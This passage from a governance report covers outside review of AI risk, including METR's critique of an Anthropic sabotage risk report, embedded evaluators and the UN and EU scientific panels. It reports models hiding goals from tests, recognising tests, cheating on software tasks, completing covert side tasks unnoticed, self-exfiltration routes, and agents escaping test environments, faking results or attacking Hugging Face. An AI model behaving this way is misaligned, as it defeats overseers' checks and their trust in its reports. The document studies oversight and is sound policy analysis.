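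It is difficult to tell how much any of this affects decisions. The clearest case of influence is TC260's work on chatbots. In February 2024 the committee published detailed security requirements for generative AI services, including that a model refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer. Those requirements became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. But they mostly cover content that the authorities consider illegal or harmful, including political content, and no comparable process turns the warnings about loss of control into a test that developers must pass.

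Outsiders see even less of the advice given to China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI at which Zheng Nanning, an AI professor, gave a lecture. State media reported that President Xi Jinping then called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, but they did not publish the lecture. Without minutes or published advice, outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng persuaded the leadership of something or explained a policy it had already chosen. They cannot tell this about the expert committees either.

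### What each design gives up

It is hard for an expert body to have both access to companies' systems and independence. The British institute sees unreleased models, but it works for ministers and needs the companies' cooperation. The Academies' committee had more freedom but no special access to companies' systems. That did little harm to its biosecurity study, because universities had published many of the tools it covered. It would matter far more in a study of whether an unreleased model can escape from its test environment. The Department of Homeland Security tried to get access by appointing the companies' chief executives to its board. They knew about unreleased systems, but they also had a large stake in how the government treated their companies.

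Some advice on AI should stay secret, because a full account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the Department of Homeland Security didn't need to exempt its whole board from FACA, which already lets an agency close the sensitive part of a meeting if it gives reasons. When advice is kept secret, as it is with China's committees, outsiders can't learn from it or find out that the government ignored it. The Academies' arrangement, with public evidence, private deliberation and reviewers named afterwards, would suit most AI questions better than full secrecy or full openness.

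The American record suggests that a legal mandate does less than one might expect to help an advisory body survive a change of government. The Homeland Security board had no mandate and disappeared within weeks, but NAIAC, which has one, is apparently idle. Technical staff may be more durable, because a new minister who dislikes their priorities can still use their skills. The CAISI team, for example, survived the change of administration with a new name and different instructions. This danger hardly arises in China, where the ruling party doesn't change, but a committee there whose sponsor loses interest has no opposition party to complain on its behalf.

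A government deciding about unreleased models should probably hire testers first, because outside advisers can't make up for evidence that nobody has gathered. It would still need outsiders to challenge the testers' conclusions, with enough protection to keep doing so when the answers are unwelcome. Congress could give NAIAC's members some of that protection fairly easily when it renews the 2020 law, by letting them call their own meetings and requiring the White House to reply to their reports.

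## How do AI companies use outside experts?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind consult outside experts, but none gives them a vote on whether to train or release a model.

Under Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff write a risk report every three to six months, ask colleagues to find weaknesses in it and usually seek comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether to approve the report and any training or release plans that depend on it. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, after they have decided. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and the trust must approve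 the report themselves.

OpenAI's leaders also decide for themselves, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the company's nonprofit parent is ultimately responsible for these decisions, and safety and security is the one narrow area in which it kept full control. Google DeepMind also leaves approval to internal councils. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that DeepMind promised only to "explore" how to involve independent third parties in its framework that year.

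### Where outsiders come in

Outside experts who advise on a model do one of three jobs. Domain specialists, such as virologists, write test questions or try to get the model to give dangerous help, often for a fee. Outside testers run their own experiments. Outside reviewers read the company's argument that a model is safe and judge whether the evidence supports it. The other advisers are internal safety groups and board committees. Internal safety groups see more of a model than anyone else, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Board committees can overrule executives but depend on them for most of their information.

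Outside testers have usually had little time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before a release was two to three weeks. Some testers got versions of the model without safety filters, or without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Such access matters because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

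In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence the public report disclosed but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

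Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. So even when the tests are good, somebody has to check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough.

### How METR reviewed a sabotage risk report

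Anthropic first tried this kind of review in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with one review by other staff and another by METR. The report assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

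Anthropic's next sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the review process in unusual detail. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text, including the passages it wanted to remove from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points. It also saw a draft of an internal review and had its own measurements of the model's capabilities.

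Opus 4.6 was already public, so METR's review couldn't have delayed its release. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them and public safety for the fifth. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could safely have published part of another passage. But it accepted that publishing all five would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

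Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It considered eight routes to sabotage, such as a model copying itself off the company's computers or poisoning the training data of later models, and made four general claims about why sabotage was unlikely:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Its current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Mostly agreed |
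| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Agreed, but found significant weaknesses in the argument |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but its doubt about hidden goals is still serious, because finding no evidence of such goals means little if the model can hide them. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests, and Anthropic hadn't studied in depth how that changed the model's behaviour. METR had also seen the model cheat on software tasks, including in more than 10% of runs on one set.

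One of METR's more telling criticisms drew on the model's published system card and needed no special access. To argue that the model could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months. The system card showed that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR said the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

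Anthropic's private answers strengthened its case on some points and weakened it on others. In one experiment, the model had done well at carrying out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

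METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections, six minor ones, and a ninth point that private correspondence had already largely settled. One significant objection was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so nobody could test for them. METR kept its objections about test awareness and the staff survey.

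Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it had METR reword only one minor point, about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. METR published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommended that readers use the earlier one. This was a good choice, because a review of only the corrected text would have hidden most of what the reviewers found.

METR was harsher two months later, when it reviewed another Anthropic report's section on the risks of automating AI research. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

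### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic seems to have sought METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 largely by choice. Version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, requires outside review only when a risk report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. The second is that Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic's own officers and trustees decide whether a report meets these conditions.

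In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could now request an outside review of any risk report, and that the reviewers would need the trust's approval (Anthropic, 2026). Under the policy, reviewers must know how a dangerous model could fool its testers, and they can't have money in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

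In a full review, the reviewers get a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. METR did not have as strong a right to publish in February.

However, Anthropic shares the report with reviewers only around the time it goes to the board and the trust. By then, the two officers have usually approved it. The company hopes to finish outside reviews earlier in future. It expects to spend some time answering the reviewers' questions, but the policy doesn't require it to reply to their criticisms or change anything. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the new risk reports for making the company more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

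### How specialists inform a threshold judgement

Biologists contribute earlier, when a company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped build several of the tests for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the card, describes three of them. One asked the model to design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus, and another was a multiple-choice virology test. The third asked it to design pieces of DNA that could assemble into a virus after getting past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order.

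These scores don't establish whether the model has crossed the threshold. Since May 2026, Anthropic has set its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons at a model that could do the job of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists throughout a weapons project. SecureBio can show that a model does well at several steps of such a project. Anthropic's staff must then judge whether the model could do the specialist's job from start to finish, and its two officers have to approve their judgement.

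SecureBio also has some of the weakest publication rights of the outside groups. It needs Anthropic's permission to release its results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. If its biologists thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from their tests, they might not be free to explain why.

Cybersecurity specialists have a less direct effect at Anthropic, because its policy sets no separate threshold for hacking, though strong results in hacking tests could still make sabotage look more plausible. OpenAI treats cybersecurity as a separate risk category. The Future of Life Institute lists British and American government institutes among the outsiders that tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models before release.

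Cyber testers may also want to keep their questions secret, since a company that sees them could train its model on the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind describing a test designed so that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expected this guarantee to matter most in cybersecurity and in tests run by governments.

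### The August 2026 investigations

After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders reviewed a company's account of what had already gone wrong. On 26 August OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation, and three outside researchers published theirs in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and aimed to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved.

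The researchers had six days in total, which is short for an incident of this size. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had only two days and that OpenAI later invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

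OpenAI also helped to set the limits of the inquiry. According to Greenblatt (2026), it defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, although the published report covers the period from 26 June. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Their statement is reassuring about the material they saw, but readers can learn little from it about material the researchers didn't see. Fortune's reporter noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed.

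There should probably also have been many such investigations rather than one. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The incidents may differ greatly in severity. METR has counted 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

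A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* said that OpenAI's terms allowed less access and editorial independence than the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should force companies to cooperate after serious incidents.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

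On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer to check its safety claims. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

OpenAI also proposed that month that developers should make a safety case before they start a frontier training run. This would bring scrutiny forward to a point when little would be lost by stopping. The new model couldn't be tested yet, so the case would have to rest on results from earlier models and on plans for containing and monitoring the new one. An outside reviewer could judge those plans, and an embedded evaluator could later check whether the company had followed them. Neither check seems to be in place yet. OpenAI described its November assessments as complementing its safety cases, but none of them appears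 to be a review of a safety case before training starts.

Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator in early October and agreeing to pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

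On 15 October Anthropic announced a more convincing arrangement, which gives six METR employees desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company has no veto over what METR publishes and can remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly. So far METR is the only evaluator with the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access.

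OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The public terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or protected exchanges with lawyers, and usually no details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
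| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

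Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the organisation can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

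These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

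Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, employees who saw this happen may hesitate to point evaluators towards a problem.

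### Can a company choose who checks it?

All these arrangements are open to objection because the company picks its reviewers, sometimes pays them and can restrict what they see. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation of OpenAI would not give the company the final say over much of what investigators examine.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for accepting such access anyway. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model shortly before release, so they could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Some dangers come from models that a company uses internally and may not release for months. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where a model runs. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.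 Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but the argument seems right, because nobody can check from outside whether a company monitors all its agents.

It doesn't follow that the company must control the work. METR has near-employee access at Anthropic but can examine only a single training run at OpenAI, so letting outsiders in doesn't by itself require limits as tight as OpenAI's. Reviewers don't have to take the company's money either. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. The objection is a good reason to demand better terms, but not to keep evaluators out until a perfectly independent system exists.

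The right to publish without a veto is probably the most important of these terms, because a reviewer who has it can also report the other restrictions. If Apollo can't answer a question, readers will at least learn why. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those are among the models outsiders know least about.

Reviewers also need to choose what to look at. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it worked mostly from Anthropic's argument and answers to its own questions. That was enough to find weak reasoning, but METR would probably have missed a dangerous fact that nobody at the company had noticed or mentioned. An embedded evaluator who can search internal records and talk to any engineer has a much better chance of finding such a fact.

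The clearest gap in AI companies' arrangements with outside experts is the lack of a duty to respond. Anthropic answered METR's criticisms and revised its report, but its policy would have let it ignore them. The National Academies require a committee to answer every comment from its reviewers, and an AI company could do the same for every significant objection. This would take little work, and it would do the most good if the company had to publish its answers before releasing the model.

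Even then, the company could respond to its reviewers and release the model anyway. In June 2026, Amodei called for the law to go further, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under such a law, a company that disagreed with its reviewers would have to persuade a regulator as well.

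## Who sits on these bodies, and how independent are they?

An employee of Google or Meta can sit on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI but not on the European Union's. The advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report works differently again, because governments choose its members and often send officials. The main rules compare as follows:

| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report's advisory panel |
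|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 | 60 | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (2026 edition) |
| Who nominates | Experts apply to an open call; governments may put names forward | Experts apply to an open call | Governments and the three organisations |
| Who appoints | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission | In effect, whoever nominates |
| Quotas | At most two members of any nationality | One to three per member state; at least 80% from the EU and EFTA countries in the EEA | One nominee per country or organisation |
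| Term | Three years, to 11 February 2029 | Two years, renewable | No fixed term apparent |
| Industry ties | Members may work for companies but must disclose interests | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations | No specific ban apparent |

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 places, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, Guterres said when the General Assembly appointed the members. He had sent the Assembly exactly 40 names, so governments could accept or reject his list but not choose among candidates. The members are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

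More than 1,000 people applied for the EU's 60 places, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), one of whose professors won a seat. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. Suitable candidates who missed out went onto a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

### What the members work on

The public lists don't sort members by field, so the counts in the table below are rough. Anyone whose main job appears to be at a company is listed under industry, whatever they study, and everyone else is listed under what seems to be their main subject. Technical AI safety means work on testing or controlling advanced models, or on making them pursue the goals their developers intend.

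The UN figures come from the short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. The European Commission's web page lists only names and nationalities, so the EU figures rely on what members are publicly known for and are much less certain.

| Main field | UN panel | EU panel (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 1 | 16 |
| Other machine learning and computing | 28 | 21 |
| Security and biology | 0 | 5 |
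| Law and policy | 0 | 11 |
| Ethics and social science | 4 | 5 |
| Industry | 7 | None apparent |
| Unclear | 0 | 2 |

Several UN members could reasonably go in another row. Yoshua Bengio is the only one listed as a technical safety researcher, but Qinghua Lu, who works on AI engineering at Australia's national research agency, also contributes to safety efforts. Aleksandra Korolova is a computer scientist, but she is listed under ethics and social science because she studies AI's effects on society. The 28 in the largest group include a physicist and a physician. In the EU column, each of the first two figures could be wrong by five or so, because many machine-learning researchers also study how models fail. The Commission publishes biographies in a separate document, which would allow a firmer count.

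Despite these uncertainties, some gaps are clear. No UN panel member's biography lists law, cybersecurity or biosecurity first. Lior Rokach applies machine learning to cybersecurity, among other fields, and Bilal Mateen trained as a doctor and now works on digital health. Yet the panel's first brief was about a cyberattack by AI agents, so the panel must have relied heavily on a few members or on outsiders it consulted informally.

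The EU panel has more security specialists, but perhaps only two of its 60 members work mainly on biosecurity. If a new model seemed able to help someone design a virus, 31 members would have to support an alert, and most would have to rely on a few colleagues' judgment of the biology. Social scientists and ethicists are also scarce. The panel seems to have nobody who currently works at a frontier developer, a result of its rule on industry ties.

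### Quotas or frontier specialists?

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, objected to national quotas before the Commission chose the EU panel. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) explained that member states had to approve the rules and used that power to secure places for their nationals. He doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus would always have someone ready to help with the most advanced AI. In his view, earlier European expert groups had mixed results relying on generalists, many of whom knew public policy better than new technology.

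He wanted people who had tested the companies' advanced models from outside, including researchers in their twenties and thirties with time to do the work. The Code of Practice had benefited from vice-chairs like these. He also pointed out that the Commission could depart from the quota. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) gives each country a place only if it has a suitable candidate and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects.

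One argument for quotas is legitimacy. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that governments give political legitimacy to institutions that represent different national circumstances. Another argument is that quotas may make a panel's work more useful. National authorities can ask the EU panel for help, and a member who knows how a country's regulator works may give better advice. At the UN, a panel drawn from the few countries that build frontier models might not have thought to check whether safety protections work in languages with little training data.

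The EU quota seems to have done less harm than Zenner feared. Every member state has at least one national on the panel, but those 27 guaranteed places left more than half the panel open. The Commission's list has 49 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway, just above the 80% minimum of 48. Liechtenstein has no member. Zenner counts Switzerland towards the 80%, but the rule covers only EFTA members in the European Economic Area, which Switzerland has not joined.

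The quota also depends on nationality rather than place of work. Mantas Mazeika fills a Lithuanian place but is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that works on catastrophic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the panel's chair and its only Irish member, works at the University of Cambridge. Small countries can therefore be represented by frontier specialists who have moved abroad. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the appointment of three researchers who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationals, and all three count against the 12 places for people from elsewhere. The Commission could make more room for specialists by counting people who work in Europe as European, whatever their nationality.

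Quotas make more sense for the UN panel, whose reports are meant for every government. It also has larger gaps in specialist knowledge, though its nationality rule is probably not the main reason. The limit of two members per country doesn't prevent the Secretary-General from choosing a lawyer from Kenya or a biosecurity expert from Brazil. He could fill several of these gaps in the next panel without making it less representative.

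### Future risks or present harms?

Tucker and colleagues, who criticised the UN panel's shared wording, also complain that the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They think this emphasis mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. They want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its subjects.

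Three of them, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), returned to the subject after the panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say a harmful shortcut was the logical route for agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They think the panel should have asked why OpenAI's security was poor and who should be liable, and that choosing this incident for a first brief already favoured the "loss of control" story. They also object that the panel describes agents as if they had motives, although the panel states in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour.

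OpenAI may have been careless, and its training may also have produced agents that break rules they can state. Liability would give the company a reason to be more careful, but engineers would still need to know what went wrong in training. The panel discussed liability and noted that it raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too big for one company to pay. A specialist in accident law could have told the panel which of those questions courts have already answered for other technologies. No member's biography puts law first, so the panel's thin treatment of liability may reflect the lack of a specialist more than hostility to the idea.

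Safety researchers hold one of the UN panel's 40 places, or perhaps two, which doesn't support the claim that they dominate it. They could still have more influence than their numbers suggest, because Bengio co-chairs the panel, has a role in all three of these bodies and is by far the best known of the panel's scientists. But many machine-learning researchers who don't specialise in safety also worry about frontier AI, so the panel's emphasis may reflect what most members thought after reading the evidence. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without an account of how the panel ranked its subjects.

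McNeil (2026) sees a different slant. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, he thinks that the panel too readily accepts that AI should spread quickly, with private investment, even in countries that would become dependent on foreign companies. He argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political, however carefully the panel handles evidence. This is a fair point. A panel with more social scientists would also have to make political choices, and the most it could do is state them openly.

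The EU panel has many safety researchers. About 16 members work mainly on technical safety, and several of the policy specialists come from organisations that focus on severe risks. Many members also know each other. Five, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university. ELLIS (2026), a network of European machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel.

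Some of this is deliberate. The eight areas of expertise in the Commission's call include loss of control, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power, while discrimination and fundamental rights appear only as examples within broader areas. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AIA Scientific Panel Submission* (2024) had asked the Commission to name model testing, safety engineering and risk assessment in its criteria, but also ethics and social science.

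In announcing Mazeika's appointment, CAIS said that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" the organisation's own objective. That is not improper, but critics would notice if a company wrote the same about one of its employees. A tilt towards safety specialists is reasonable for a panel that may have to judge whether a model can escape from its test environment. It is less helpful for the panel's work on harmful manipulation, which depends on knowing how people respond to a model's outputs.

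### Documented ties and evidence of bias

Four members of the UN panel have their main jobs at American technology companies, as Oweke pointed out in June. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Oweke added that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

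The other three members in the industry row are Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing; Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs CoastGIS; and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank. Neznamov is the Russian member whose suspected conflict of interest led Ukraine to abstain in February. The Russian state controls Sberbank, so his post ties him to a government as well as a company.

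No member of the UN panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but the four Americans' employers are not necessarily neutral about those companies. When the panel wrote its brief on OpenAI's agents, Google and Meta competed with OpenAI, and Microsoft was one of its largest investors. Employees could be tempted to make OpenAI look worse if they work for a competitor, or better if they work for an investor. It is unclear whether the four helped write the brief.

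The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But when Tucker and colleagues examined the Preliminary Report in July, they found no declarations from individual members. The panel did list its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel gave no amounts or conditions, and didn't distinguish money from in-kind support. Tucker and colleagues added that none of this is evidence of capture.

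A more serious accusation followed on 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway someone's judgement, so an acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor. Evidence of that would have to come from the drafting, such as a warning that became milder after a company's employee commented on it, or from a clear pattern of findings that favoured the funders. No such evidence seems to be public. If anything, the published texts suggest the opposite, because the panel warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies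 and criticised OpenAI. But the drafts are private, so outsiders can't rule out smaller changes.

The ties matter even without proof of bias, because a government that dislikes a finding can point to the donor instead of answering the argument. The panel has published too little for anyone to show that the donor did not influence the finding.

The EU has stricter rules. Members may not work for or have a contract with any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, when they apply or while they serve. Applicants must declare the past five years' jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts, along with research support and current investments above a certain value. They must also declare relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss a member who stops meeting the independence requirements.

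The ban applies to members personally, so some ties remain. Panel member Hjalmar Wijk was one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. His employer, METR, is conducting assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has evaluators inside OpenAI.

These ties are as real as those on the UN panel, and again there is no sign that they have biased anyone. They probably help the panel, since few other people in Europe know as much about how these companies control their agents. But if the panel had to assess whether OpenAI had chosen good outside evaluators, Wijk and Hobbhahn would in effect be judging their own organisations.

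The call also does not require a waiting period after someone leaves a company. A researcher could resign from an AI developer one day and apply the next, as long as they listed the old job in their declaration.

### What each remedy costs

Keeping people with industry ties off a panel is the simplest remedy. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, wanted the EU to apply it strictly. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who believes that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL also argued that if the panel isn't objectively impartial, AI companies will be able to bring legal challenges against decisions based on its advice, as happened in a recent pharmaceuticals case. This argument is stronger for the EU panel than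 for the UN's, because the EU panel's advice can lead to fines.

But ICCL also claims that AI companies have spent years establishing think tanks and capturing universities. If that is right, a ban on employees wouldn't be enough. A ban that also covered grants would exclude a large share of the best researchers, many of whom, Zenner notes, have had research grants from companies or contracts to test models. Even a ban on employees alone would exclude the companies' own engineers, who know the most about unreleased systems. The companies would also still have influence over a panel of complete outsiders, because it would depend on test results that they chose to publish.

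A panel can recover some of this knowledge by treating company staff as witnesses. The EU panel can question them at a hearing, and the International AI Safety Report let companies comment on drafts without giving them a say in the text. An engineer can then correct a factual mistake but can't vote on the conclusion. This works less well when the panel doesn't know what to ask, since a company employee on the panel might have mentioned a problem that a witness would keep quiet about.

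A panel loses much less expertise by requiring disclosure, because most experts can carry on as before, though a few may refuse to publish their finances. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN panel's practice in July resembled the IPCC's, but there was no sign of a comparable committee. Public declarations would suit the UN panel better, because journalists will look for its members' ties anyway.

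The EU's declaration form is a good model. It covers support for the member's research organisation as well as for the member, and it includes support from non-profit bodies with an interest in the field, so it should reveal a foundation grant that a question about company money would miss. However, readers who learn that Barral works for Google DeepMind still don't know how much to discount a report she helped to write.

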